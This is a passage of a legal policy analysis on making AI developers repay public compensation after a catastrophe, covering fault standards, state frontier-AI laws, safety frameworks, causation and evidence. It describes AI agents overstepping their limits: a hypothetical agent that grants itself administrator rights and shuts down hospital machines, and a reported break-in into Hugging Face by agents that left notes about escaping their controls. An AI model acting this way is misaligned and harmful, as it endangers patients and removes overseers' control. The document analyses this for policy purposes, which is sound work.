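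Barbier defined gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care required, or a failure to take even slight care. He rejected BP's argument that the government also had to prove a culpable state of mind. He found that BP's handling of the test met this definition, and that a series of smaller failures, including decisions about the cement, together also amounted to gross negligence. He put 67 percent of the fault on BP, 30 percent on the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3 percent on Halliburton, which supplied the cement.

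In January 2015 the judge found that 3.19 million barrels had gone into the Gulf. At that volume, the finding of gross negligence raised BP's maximum penalty from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. BP settled with the federal government and the Gulf states for $20.8 billion, including a $5.5 billion Clean Water Act penalty, and the court approved the deal in April 2016. The case shows that a court can find a very large company grossly negligent on technical evidence. The finding took almost four and a half years, and BP was already paying claims by then.

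This closely resembles the memo case, because in both a safety test gave an alarming result and the people who saw it explained it away without telling senior management. A court that followed Barbier could well find the AI developer grossly negligent. The developer could reply that an abnormal reading in a real well an hour before a blowout is a much more urgent warning than three bad runs in a simulation, and that drilling had well-understood rules for what the test should show.

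The same ruling also shows that a developer's liability can depend on whose conduct counts as the company's. For the Clean Water Act penalty, Barbier attributed the employees' conduct to BP. For punitive damages under maritime law, he was bound by a narrower rule, which required the misconduct to come from company policy or from an official with policymaking authority. BP therefore owed no punitive damages for the same conduct.

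An AI scheme could combine triggers, as the Oil Pollution Act does. A developer might have to repay the first $5 billion regardless of fault, and everything the state paid if it had been grossly negligent. In the hospital outage, the state would recover $5 billion from a developer that was merely careless, leaving a public cost of $35 billion. It would recover $25 billion from a grossly negligent one, leaving $15 billion. A violation of a federal safety rule would be much easier to prove, but that trigger would do little for AI until federal regulators wrote such rules.

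### Recklessness

Recklessness depends mainly on what a person knew. Under the Restatement, people are reckless if they know of a risk (or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone in their position) and fail to take a precaution so easy compared with the danger that the failure shows indifference. Criminal law usually requires more. Under the Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, people are reckless only if they "consciously" disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

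The memo case could go either way. The team lead knew about the three bad runs, and two weeks' work is a small burden compared with a hospital outage, which might be enough under the Restatement whatever the team lead thought about the simulation. Under the criminal definition, an honest belief that the simulation was faulty would probably be a defense. The state would check whether the team lead had any basis for that belief, such as an earlier bug report. A message such as "we can't afford to look into this before launch" would discredit the claim.

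Making a reckless developer repay the state is easy to defend, because the developer was warned and went ahead anyway. But a developer can avoid warnings by not looking for them. If it had never simulated a hospital network, there would have been no bad runs and no memo, and the state would struggle to show that anyone knew of the danger. Managers would soon notice that diligent testing exposes the company, and might start asking staff to raise concerns by telephone rather than in writing. The Restatement's wording about obvious risks only partly solves this problem, since few risks from a new kind of AI agent are obvious to someone who hasn't tested it.

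### Willful misconduct

Courts and legislatures have defined willful misconduct both broadly and narrowly, although it sounds like the clearest category. Barbier held that recklessness was enough, so BP had also committed willful misconduct. Congress defined the term far more strictly in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, which protects makers of vaccines and other emergency products from most lawsuits. To sue, a victim must show that the company acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

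The act also makes willful misconduct hard to prove. The victim needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. As the Congressional Research Service (2006) explains, conduct that federal regulators oversee cannot count as willful misconduct if the government has taken no enforcement action over it, or if its action ended without a penalty. Under a similar rule in an AI recovery statute, the Treasury's claim could fail because a regulator had not acted before the disaster.

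The memo case would fail under both the 2005 definition and the usual one. The team lead did not want to harm anyone and did not know that harm would probably follow. The executives knew nothing. To win, the state would have to prove that they had released the agent expecting hospital outages.

The argument for such a high bar is that companies might refuse to join a program the government badly needs if they could be made to pay for honest mistakes, even bad ones. Congress has accepted that argument more than once. The swine flu law of 1976 let the government recover for negligence. The smallpox vaccine law of 2002 also made the government the defendant, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the government was liable only for the negligence of vaccine makers and the people who gave the injections. But it could recover from them only for gross negligence, recklessness, illegal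 conduct, willful misconduct or breach of contract. The 2005 act went further and let victims sue a manufacturer only for willful misconduct.

That reasoning is weak when applied to a commercial AI agent. If the state could recover money only for willful misconduct, it could seldom do so, because developers rarely intend their products to fail.

### Whose knowledge counts

The result in the memo case depends almost as much on whose conduct the statute counts as on the degree of fault.

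| Trigger | If any employee's conduct counts | If only executives' conduct counts |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Probably met | Met if the executives failed to set up a reasonable way of passing on warnings |
| Gross negligence | Arguable, and stronger if the court follows Barbier | Unlikely, unless there was no system at all for passing on warnings |
| Recklessness | Depends on what the team lead knew and believed | Not met, unless the executives had obvious reasons to ask and chose not to |
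| Willful misconduct | Not met | Not met |

A legislature could choose gross negligence as a tough trigger, but the trigger would lose most of its effect if it counted only senior officials' fault, as the standard US defense indemnity does. A recklessness trigger that counted the fault of everyone involved in testing would reach more cases than a gross negligence trigger limited to the board.

On balance, gross negligence is the best of the four standards for recovering the full amount. The statute should define it as an extreme departure from reasonable care, without requiring proof of what anyone believed, and should count the conduct of everyone who tests a model or approves its release. It should also say that failing to test for an obvious danger, or failing to pass on a serious warning, can be gross negligence, which would remove most of the advantage a developer could gain from not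 knowing about a danger. Ordinary negligence would be a reasonable standard for requiring a smaller, fixed repayment, since a developer could insure against some of it and would survive paying it.

How serious the developer's fault must be is a judgment about fairness as much as evidence. Someone who thinks frontier AI is so dangerous that even small mistakes are intolerable has good reason to prefer that the whole amount be recoverable for negligence, or without any fault requirement.

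### Why US nuclear contractors don't repay

Congress has also considered and rejected a right of recovery. Private companies and universities run the US government's nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, and the Price-Anderson Act requires the Energy Department to indemnify them against claims from a nuclear accident, even if they acted with gross negligence or willful misconduct. When Congress renewed the act in 1988, critics wanted the government to be able to recover its payments from contractors in such cases.

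The critics made much the same argument as supporters of pay-and-recover. They also complained that taxpayers were paying these contractors fees and would have to cover the cost of their wrongdoing too. The critics could also point to decades of pollution at weapons sites such as Hanford in Washington state and Fernald in Ohio, where contractors had worked under government indemnities.

Opponents worried that contractors would leave. A university that runs a laboratory as a public service has little reason to risk its endowment. DuPont ran the Savannah River weapons plant for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, which is too little to justify risking ruin. The Energy Department also directs much of the work, so a contractor accused of gross negligence could often reply that the department had known about the practice and approved it. And regulators can punish unsafe conduct before it hurts anyone,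 while a lawsuit has to wait for an accident.

Congress chose penalties to hold contractors to account without exposing them to the cost of a catastrophe. The 1988 amendments allowed civil penalties of up to $100,000 a day for each violation of nuclear safety rules, and made knowing and willful violations a crime in some cases. Several nonprofit laboratories were originally exempt from the civil penalties. Nonprofit contractors now have to pay them, but no more in a year than the fees they earn that year. The Energy Department's current contract clause, in its supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, still lists both civil and criminal penalties and contains no duty to repay.

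In the early 2000s the House of Representatives approved a much weaker right of recovery. It would have let the government sue only over intentional misconduct by a contractor's management, and recover no more than the contractor's profit under the contract. It would also have exempted nonprofit contractors. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, which renewed Price-Anderson, did not include this right of recovery.

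The argument about driving contractors away is strongest where the government needs a particular organization to do dangerous work for little profit. It would apply to some military AI contracts but not to a developer selling agents commercially. The argument for acting before an accident is better, and it applies to AI as much as to plutonium. But penalties on the 1988 scale cannot replace recovery. A violation that lasted a full year would have cost at most $36.5 million, less than 0.1 percent of the losses from the hospital outage. Penalties also depend on safety rules, and few federal ones exist for AI. A government could penalize unsafe conduct and also recover the money if a disaster follows.

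### Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which instead used recklessness to limit a liability shield, protecting a developer from liability for "critical harms" only if it did not "intentionally or recklessly" cause them. The developer would also have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its safety tests. A developer could skip the publishing requirements if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

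The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or over $100 million of computing. A critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to have contributed to the harm, either by helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

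Under that definition, if a careless developer's agent seriously injured 99 people, they could sue for negligence under ordinary law, but if it injured one more, none of them could. The hospital outage caused enough deaths to qualify, but lawyers could argue for years about whether it was criminal for an agent to shut down machines on a network it had permission to use.

OpenAI supported the bill. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, testified that states should avoid a patchwork of rules and help move toward a national standard, according to PPC Land (2026). A company spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. This argument has some merit, because the bill would have given developers a reason to publish their safety plans and follow them, and left the worst conduct open to lawsuits.

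Critics thought the bill gave developers far too much in return. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that the law on highly dangerous activities typically disregards the company's state of mind, and that intentional wrongdoing involving AI would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis the approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection for meeting a weak requirement. Anthropic also opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Scott Wisor, of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, cited a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois residents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question as he described it didn't mention the conditions, so the poll is weak evidence of what residents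 thought of this bargain.

The shield lost support quickly. By mid-April Cunningham himself thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping relief. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that in May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate it did not support the liability provision and had only been silent about it. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier support for the bill, since the shield was the main provision and Cunningham had described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee, which decides which bills move forward, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The tracking site BillTrack50 (2026) showed no further action by July. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed another bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits of large developers and contains no such shield.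 It passed the Illinois House 110–0, as Capitol News Illinois reported, and became law in July.

SB 3444 applied the line between negligence and recklessness to the victim's claim against the developer. A recovery trigger could use the same line but apply it only to the state's claim. The table assumes that the developer was negligent but not reckless, that the bill's other conditions were met, and that every available claim succeeds.

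| Rule | Victims receive | Developer pays | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law, no public fund | $25 billion | $25 billion | $0 |
| A shield like SB 3444, no public fund | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay-and-recover with a negligence trigger | $40 billion | $25 billion | $15 billion |
| Pay-and-recover with a recklessness trigger | $40 billion | $0 | $40 billion |

The developer pays nothing in the second row or the fourth, but in the fourth the patients and businesses still get their $40 billion. Compensating victims with public money can therefore address the complaint that SB 3444 abandoned them, but not Weil's other complaint, that developers need the threat of liability to make them worry about catastrophic risks. Under a recklessness trigger, a careless developer would be just as safe from paying as it would have been under the Illinois bill, and taxpayers would be $40 billion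 worse off.

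## Using breach of the developer's own safety framework as the trigger

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer says how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. A legislature could let the state recover its money whenever a disaster followed a breach of the developer's framework. A court would then compare what the company did with what it had promised, without having to decide what counts as an extreme departure from reasonable care.

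Suppose the developer in the hospital example had promised in its safety framework to run every new agent 40 times on a simulated hospital network, and not to release an agent until the head of safety had signed off on any run that damaged the network. Three of the 40 runs damaged it, and the company released the agent without a signature. The state could prove the breach with the framework, the tester's memo and the launch date. But in a gross negligence case, both sides would hire experts to argue about how a careful developer would have treated the same result.

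The developer would also find it hard to complain that it was being judged in hindsight, because it wrote the standard before the disaster, when it knew more about its agent than any regulator or judge did. But the standard helps the state recover the money only if it is precise, and the developer chooses how precise to make it.

### What developers promise

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and lists three further revisions by the end of May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines recommendations for the whole industry with a roadmap of the company's own safety work. It also has rules on the timing, contents and publication of risk reports, and on how outside reviewers are chosen and what access they get. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.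 If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

The table sorts the kinds of promises found in such frameworks by how easily a court could check them. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

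| Promise | Could a court check it? | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Run a named test before release | Yes | Test records and the release date |
| Publish a risk report by a set date | Yes | The date of publication |
| Get an outside review | Yes | The contract and the finished review |
| Restrict access to model weights to listed staff | Mostly | Access logs, if the developer kept them |
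| Protect the weights from skilled criminals | Only with expert evidence | An opinion on how good the security was |
| Use safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | No | A judgment about how much risk is acceptable |
| Take appropriate measures | No | A judgment about what was appropriate |

To decide whether the developer broke either of the last two promises, a court would have to decide whether it was negligent, so the state would gain nothing by relying on the framework.

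Even a promise that looks specific can be ambiguous. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety framework, and therefore California law, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group said that this rating required safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. A recovery statute could adopt the same rule, since only the developer could have made the text clearer.

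A framework may also not cover the accident that happens. The state laws on frameworks concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a risk of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The hospital outage is big enough to qualify, but the hospitals had put the agent on their own networks, and the developer could argue that shutting down the wrong machines was a malfunction rather than an attack or an escape. A company that wrote its framework only to satisfy these laws might have promised nothing about hospital networks.

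### What the law already attaches to a breach

California, New York and Illinois all make it unlawful for a large developer to break its own safety framework. All three count a developer as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union takes a less direct approach through its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

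| Law | Is breaking one's own framework unlawful in itself? | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315, framework duty from January 1, 2028 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general |
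| EU code of practice | No, but it can help to show a breach of the AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

California's law, reproduced in the AI legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. The topics include how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how it uses the results to decide whether to release a model, and how it secures unreleased weights. The penalty clause, California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists failure to comply with the framework as a separate violation and does not require anyone to have been hurt.

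New York's version is slightly more demanding. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. That wording gives the attorney general some basis for rejecting a framework that is too general. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also issue rules under the act, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

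The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must report and explain any material deviation from the law's requirements, which include complying with the framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists skipping the audit as another ground for a penalty. An audit that recorded the breach a year before the disaster would be far more useful than the penalty to a state trying to recover $25 billion.

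The penalties are tiny compared with the damage from a catastrophe. One million dollars is one forty-thousandth of the losses from the hospital outage. Both of the earlier laws originally had higher penalties. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million during the bill's passage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present amounts.

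A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU code promises to write a framework, follow it and tell the EU's AI Office about changes. Its legal duties come from the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the code is one way to show that they have done so. If a signatory skipped a test that its framework required, the Commission could treat that as evidence, but it would still have to find that the company had intentionally or negligently broken the act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance another way. The possible fines are much larger than the American ones, but a developer with $30 billion of annual revenue could owe only up to $900 million, a little over 2 percent of $40 billion.

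None of these penalties goes to victims or repays a compensation fund. But the laws in California and New York leave other legal remedies intact, so a recovery statute could use the same framework without conflicting with those laws.

### Whether a breach proves negligence

Under ordinary negligence law, a court can usually consider a company's breach of its own safety rules, but the breach doesn't prove negligence by itself. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a police department's training bulletins on emergency driving could be evidence of how carefully an officer should have driven, but the jury still had to decide what reasonable care required.

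Courts are wary of going further because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on water in a store's garden department. The trial judge told the jury it could treat Wal-Mart's employee manual as evidence of what the company regarded as ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, partly because it thought companies should be able to follow best practices without turning them into legal duties.

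New York is stricter still. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman injured when another audience member fell onto her in the darkened theater relied on the opera house's policy for people returning to their seats after the lights went down. The state's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. An AI developer with an unusually good framework could therefore argue in New York that the court should ignore its breach, while a developer with a mediocre one might not have that defense.

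The new state laws may change this, because a developer that breaches its framework now also violates a statute. In California, violating a safety statute creates a presumption of negligence if the violation harms someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way it was meant to prevent. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. The state could argue that SB 53 exists to prevent catastrophes such as the hospital outage. The developer would answer that the act is mainly about transparency, and that the legislature authorized only the attorney general to enforce it. No court appears to have decided this. A recovery statute should specify what a breach proves, especially since $25 billion could otherwise depend on which state's negligence law applied.

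### Whether developers would promise less

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by not making it. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a disaster at 1 percent, and the chance that its staff will break a particular promise by mistake at 2 percent. If any breach lets the state recover $25 billion after a disaster, and nothing else does, keeping that promise in the framework costs the developer $5 million on average (1 percent × 2 percent × $25 billion). Deleting it costs no money, though the developer might lose some goodwill.

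Developers have already weakened their frameworks with much less at stake. Anthropic's original policy set out the protections required at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the earlier wording, which said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 removed that unilateral commitment on February 24, 2026.

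Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to the news site Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred more flexible responses to the company binding itself in advance. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that it had learned about the policy's shortcomings over more than two years and was adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The argument about competition has merit because if one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the world may be no safer.

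Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely considered the removal of its pause commitment a broken promise, and that some concluded that laboratories' safety promises were worthless. Whether or not they are right, a recovery trigger based on that commitment would have disappeared with it. A developer that went on training without adequate protections would have breached the old text but not the new one.

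Anthropic is not alone in this. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make an adjustment more disciplined than deleting a rule, but in a recovery case the developer could still defend a missing safeguard by pointing to a competitor's recklessness.

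The timing of a change can matter as much as its content. Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with a higher level of protection. The new version narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by some insiders with access to systems that handle model weights. Anthropic called the change minor, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, criticized the company for lowering the requirement just before it had to meet it.

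These changes show how easily a company can rewrite a voluntary document, but they are weaker evidence that legal liability leads companies to dilute their commitments. The February 2026 rewrite came less than eight weeks after California's penalty took effect, but the company blamed competition and the absence of regulation, and a $1 million penalty would hardly explain such a large change.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the requirements of California's SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. There are sensible reasons for this, since a legal filing and a statement of ambitions serve different purposes. But it means that a developer can keep its more ambitious promises outside the document that the law enforces. If breaching the compliance document could cost a developer $25 billion, its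 lawyers would have a strong reason to keep that document short.

### Making a weak framework less attractive

A legislature could set minimum contents for safety frameworks. The state laws do this only in part, because they list topics and let the developer decide what to say about them. A framework that promised to test for dangerous capabilities "as appropriate" would cover the right topic but give a court almost nothing to enforce. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte in July 2026, would instead direct a Commerce Department official to write minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year.

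A few checkable minimums would help recovery more than a long list of topics. They could require a developer to test an agent in each critical setting it plans to sell to, name the person who must approve the release, and send that person every failed test. In the memo case, the third requirement alone would have sent the three bad runs to someone who could stop the launch. However, regulators would have to keep the tests up to date, and a yearly review may be too slow for a technology that changes from month to month.

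Requiring a regulator or licensed reviewer to approve frameworks would catch those that meet the minimum on paper but wouldn't control the risk. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire an independent verification organization. The organization would judge whether the framework was adequate and whether the company followed it, and would report at least every six months. The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the reviewer a lot of discretion.

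Approval could also help a developer in court. After the hospital outage, the company would say that a licensed expert had found its testing plan sufficient, much as a nuclear contractor might say that the Energy Department had approved its practices. The bill would protect reviewers from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, defined in the same narrow way as in the 2005 vaccine law, so the families would have little chance of winning a suit against a careless reviewer. The FRONTIER Act would at least allow the government to revoke a reviewer's license if the models it had verified proved unsafe. A recovery statute should treat approval as evidence that the plan was reasonable, but not that the company followed it.

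The most important safeguard is a second trigger that doesn't depend on the framework. Suppose one developer promises 40 simulations, another promises nothing, and neither runs any. If breach is the only trigger, the first owes $25 billion after a disaster and the second owes nothing, although they behaved in the same way. If the state can also recover for gross negligence, defined to include failing to test for an obvious danger, the second developer can owe $25 billion too. It then gains much less by promising nothing, and less still if ordinary negligence also triggers a smaller, fixed repayment.

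Another model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, shows how a court could judge a developer without relying on its promises. Under the bill, courts deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether the developer's safety protocols and pre-release testing were reasonable, given what the model could do. Meeting a voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim. A thin framework would count against the developer because it would suggest that the company had not planned properly for foreseeable risks. However, the parties would again have to argue about reasonableness, which the breach trigger was supposed to avoid.

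The failed shield bill in the Illinois General Assembly would generally have protected developers only if they had followed their own safety protocols. It gave them no reason to make those protocols demanding, because keeping a few easy promises would have earned them the same protection as keeping many hard ones.

Finally, the statute has to specify which version of a framework counts. All three state laws let a developer change its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, so a company could drop a test one week, release the agent the next, and explain the change afterward. A recovery statute could apply the strictest version in force at any time in the 90 days before release. It should also disregard changes made after an incident begins. If the developer had promised to shut down a misbehaving agent within six hours of a credible report, it could not escape that promise by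 deleting it on the second day of the hospital outage.

If a developer strengthens its framework after a disaster, an AI statute should bar the state from using that change to prove the developer was negligent beforehand. US federal courts generally apply this rule to safety improvements made after an accident. Without it, a developer might delay adding a safety test for fear that the state would use the change as evidence against it.

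These repairs would not stop developers from writing cautious frameworks. A company could still promise only the legal minimum and keep any more ambitious safety work private, which would leave the public knowing less about that work than it does now. But if gross negligence were a fallback trigger, the state could still recover the money in the worst cases.

### When the breach made no difference

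Companies sometimes break a promise that had nothing to do with the disaster. In a variant of the hospital example, there is no memo, and the developer tested its agent reasonably well on hospital networks. Its framework also required a test of whether the agent would help a stranger write malicious software, but managers skipped that test to meet the launch date. After the outage, investigators run the skipped test on a preserved copy of the agent, and it refuses all 200 of the test's requests. The agent had caused the outage by giving itself administrator rights during routine work, a behavior the skipped test would not have revealed.

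The developer broke a clear promise for a bad reason, but keeping it would not have saved any patients. The state's recovery depends on the statute's causation rule. The table assumes that the state has no other ground for recovery.

| Rule | What has to be proved | Developer repays | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach alone suffices | The state proves that the developer skipped the test | $25 billion | $15 billion |
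| Breach must have caused the harm | The state also proves that the test would probably have prevented the outage | $0 | $40 billion |
| Breach shifts the burden of proof | The state proves the breach, and the developer proves that the test would have made no difference | $0 if it can prove this; $25 billion if it can't | $40 billion or $15 billion |

The first rule is easy to apply, and it has some value as a deterrent, because the managers who skipped the test did not know that the agent would have passed. But a large company with a detailed framework will nearly always have broken some part of it, and after a disaster the state would look for that part. The rule would also give developers the strongest reason to cut promises from their frameworks, because breaking even one that was irrelevant to the disaster could ruin them.

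English insurance law long used a similar rule. In *De Hahn v Hartley* (1786), a shipowner had promised his insurer that a ship would sail from Liverpool with at least 50 men. It left with 46 and took on six more soon afterward in Wales. Enemies later captured the ship, and the insurer, which had already paid for the loss, got its money back, although the ship had carried more than 50 men for nearly the whole voyage. Parliament softened the rule in section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015, under which an insurer generally cannot rely on such a breach if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened.

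The Oil Pollution Act requires the state to prove causation when a company has broken a federal safety rule. That requirement gives the right result in the malicious software case, but it works badly when the developer skipped a test that might have revealed the danger. Suppose the company never ran its promised hospital simulations, and investigators later find that the agent misbehaves in 7.5 percent of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs would have revealed the problem at least once is 1 − 0.925ⁿ. Managers might still have ignored the result, so the last column assumes a 60 percent chance that they would have acted on it and prevented the outage.

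| Simulations promised | Chance of seeing the problem | Chance of preventing the outage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 19% |
| 10 | 54% | 32% |
| 20 | 79% | 47% |
| 40 | 96% | 57% |

Civil courts normally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so the state would win only in the last row. This standard would perversely favor a developer that had promised five simulations over one that had promised 40, and a company with a record of ignoring warnings over one that took them seriously.

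A presumption borrowed from product liability law would solve the second problem. When a manufacturer fails to warn customers of a danger, courts in many US states presume that the customers would have read and followed a proper warning. An AI statute could likewise require courts to presume that a developer would have acted on a bad test result as its framework required. The outcome would then depend on the middle column, and the state would win in every row except the first.

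Shifting the burden of proof would make the biggest difference when evidence is missing. If the developer had deleted the version of the agent that it released, nobody could go back and run the test it skipped, so whichever side had the burden of proof on causation, the state or the developer, would lose. It is fairer for the developer to lose, because it chose to skip the test and controlled the evidence of what the test would have shown. US maritime courts have applied an even stricter rule since *The Pennsylvania* (1873). After a collision, the owner of a ship that broke a rule meant to prevent collisions must show that the breach could not have been one of the causes.

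The statute also has to say how much the developer must disprove. If a developer only had to show that the skipped test would probably have made no difference, one that skipped five promised simulations would avoid repayment, since they would have missed the problem 68 percent of the time. Under the formula in the Insurance Act, that developer would have to repay the state, because skipping the simulations increased the risk of the outage. The developer that skipped the malicious software test would avoid repayment under either rule.

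The Insurance Act's formula is the best of these options for AI, but it is harsh on a company whose breach added only slightly to the danger. A legislature could reduce this problem by applying the formula only to a short list of promises, such as running tests before release, reporting failures to the person who approves the release, and shutting down an agent that misbehaves. A court would weigh breach of any other promise as evidence of negligence or gross negligence, along with the other evidence.

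To disprove anything, the developer would need to have kept a copy of each released model and its test records. The Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years after release, and would let a court infer that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer. It doesn't expressly require them to keep the model itself. A recovery statute should require this, because in the malicious software case the preserved copy is worth $25 billion to the developer.

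## Proving fault and deciding whether to sue

When the state sues to recover its $40 billion, the developer will hold most of the evidence about what went wrong. The hospitals, their contractor and the cloud company that ran the agent will hold most of the rest.

| What the state must do | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | A copy of the released agent, backups, disk images | The developer, the hospitals, the cloud company |
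| Establish what the agent did | Logs of its commands, network records, incident reports | The developer, the hospitals, the cloud company |
| Link that to a decision by the developer | Test results, the tester's memo, staff messages, the release approval | The developer |
| Exclude or apportion other causes | Configuration settings, users' instructions, contracts, security logs | The contractor, the hospitals, the developer |
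| Prove that the payments were reasonable | Claim files, medical records, accounts, the fund's rules | The compensation fund |

### Preserving the evidence

Companies routinely delete logs, sometimes within weeks. Hospitals can destroy evidence too, since the quickest way to reopen a ward may be to wipe its computers. The state would therefore have to act during the outage, by paying specialists to copy the hospitals' disks and telling the developer to keep its records.

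State officials acted fairly quickly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Republican attorneys general had warned the company to preserve evidence (Mack 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). The demand came from 15 states and covered notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A subpoena goes further and requires the company to hand over its records. Alabama had issued one by late August (Gold 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*), and California has also issued one (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*).

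The penalty for losing records can be mild. In US federal courts, if a company carelessly loses electronic records it should have kept, the judge can order steps to repair the harm to the other side. But the judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to keep them from its opponent. In the hospital case, a developer that carelessly let its logs expire might leave the state without evidence or the benefit of that presumption. A recovery statute should apply the presumption to careless losses too.

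### Connecting the agent's actions to a human decision

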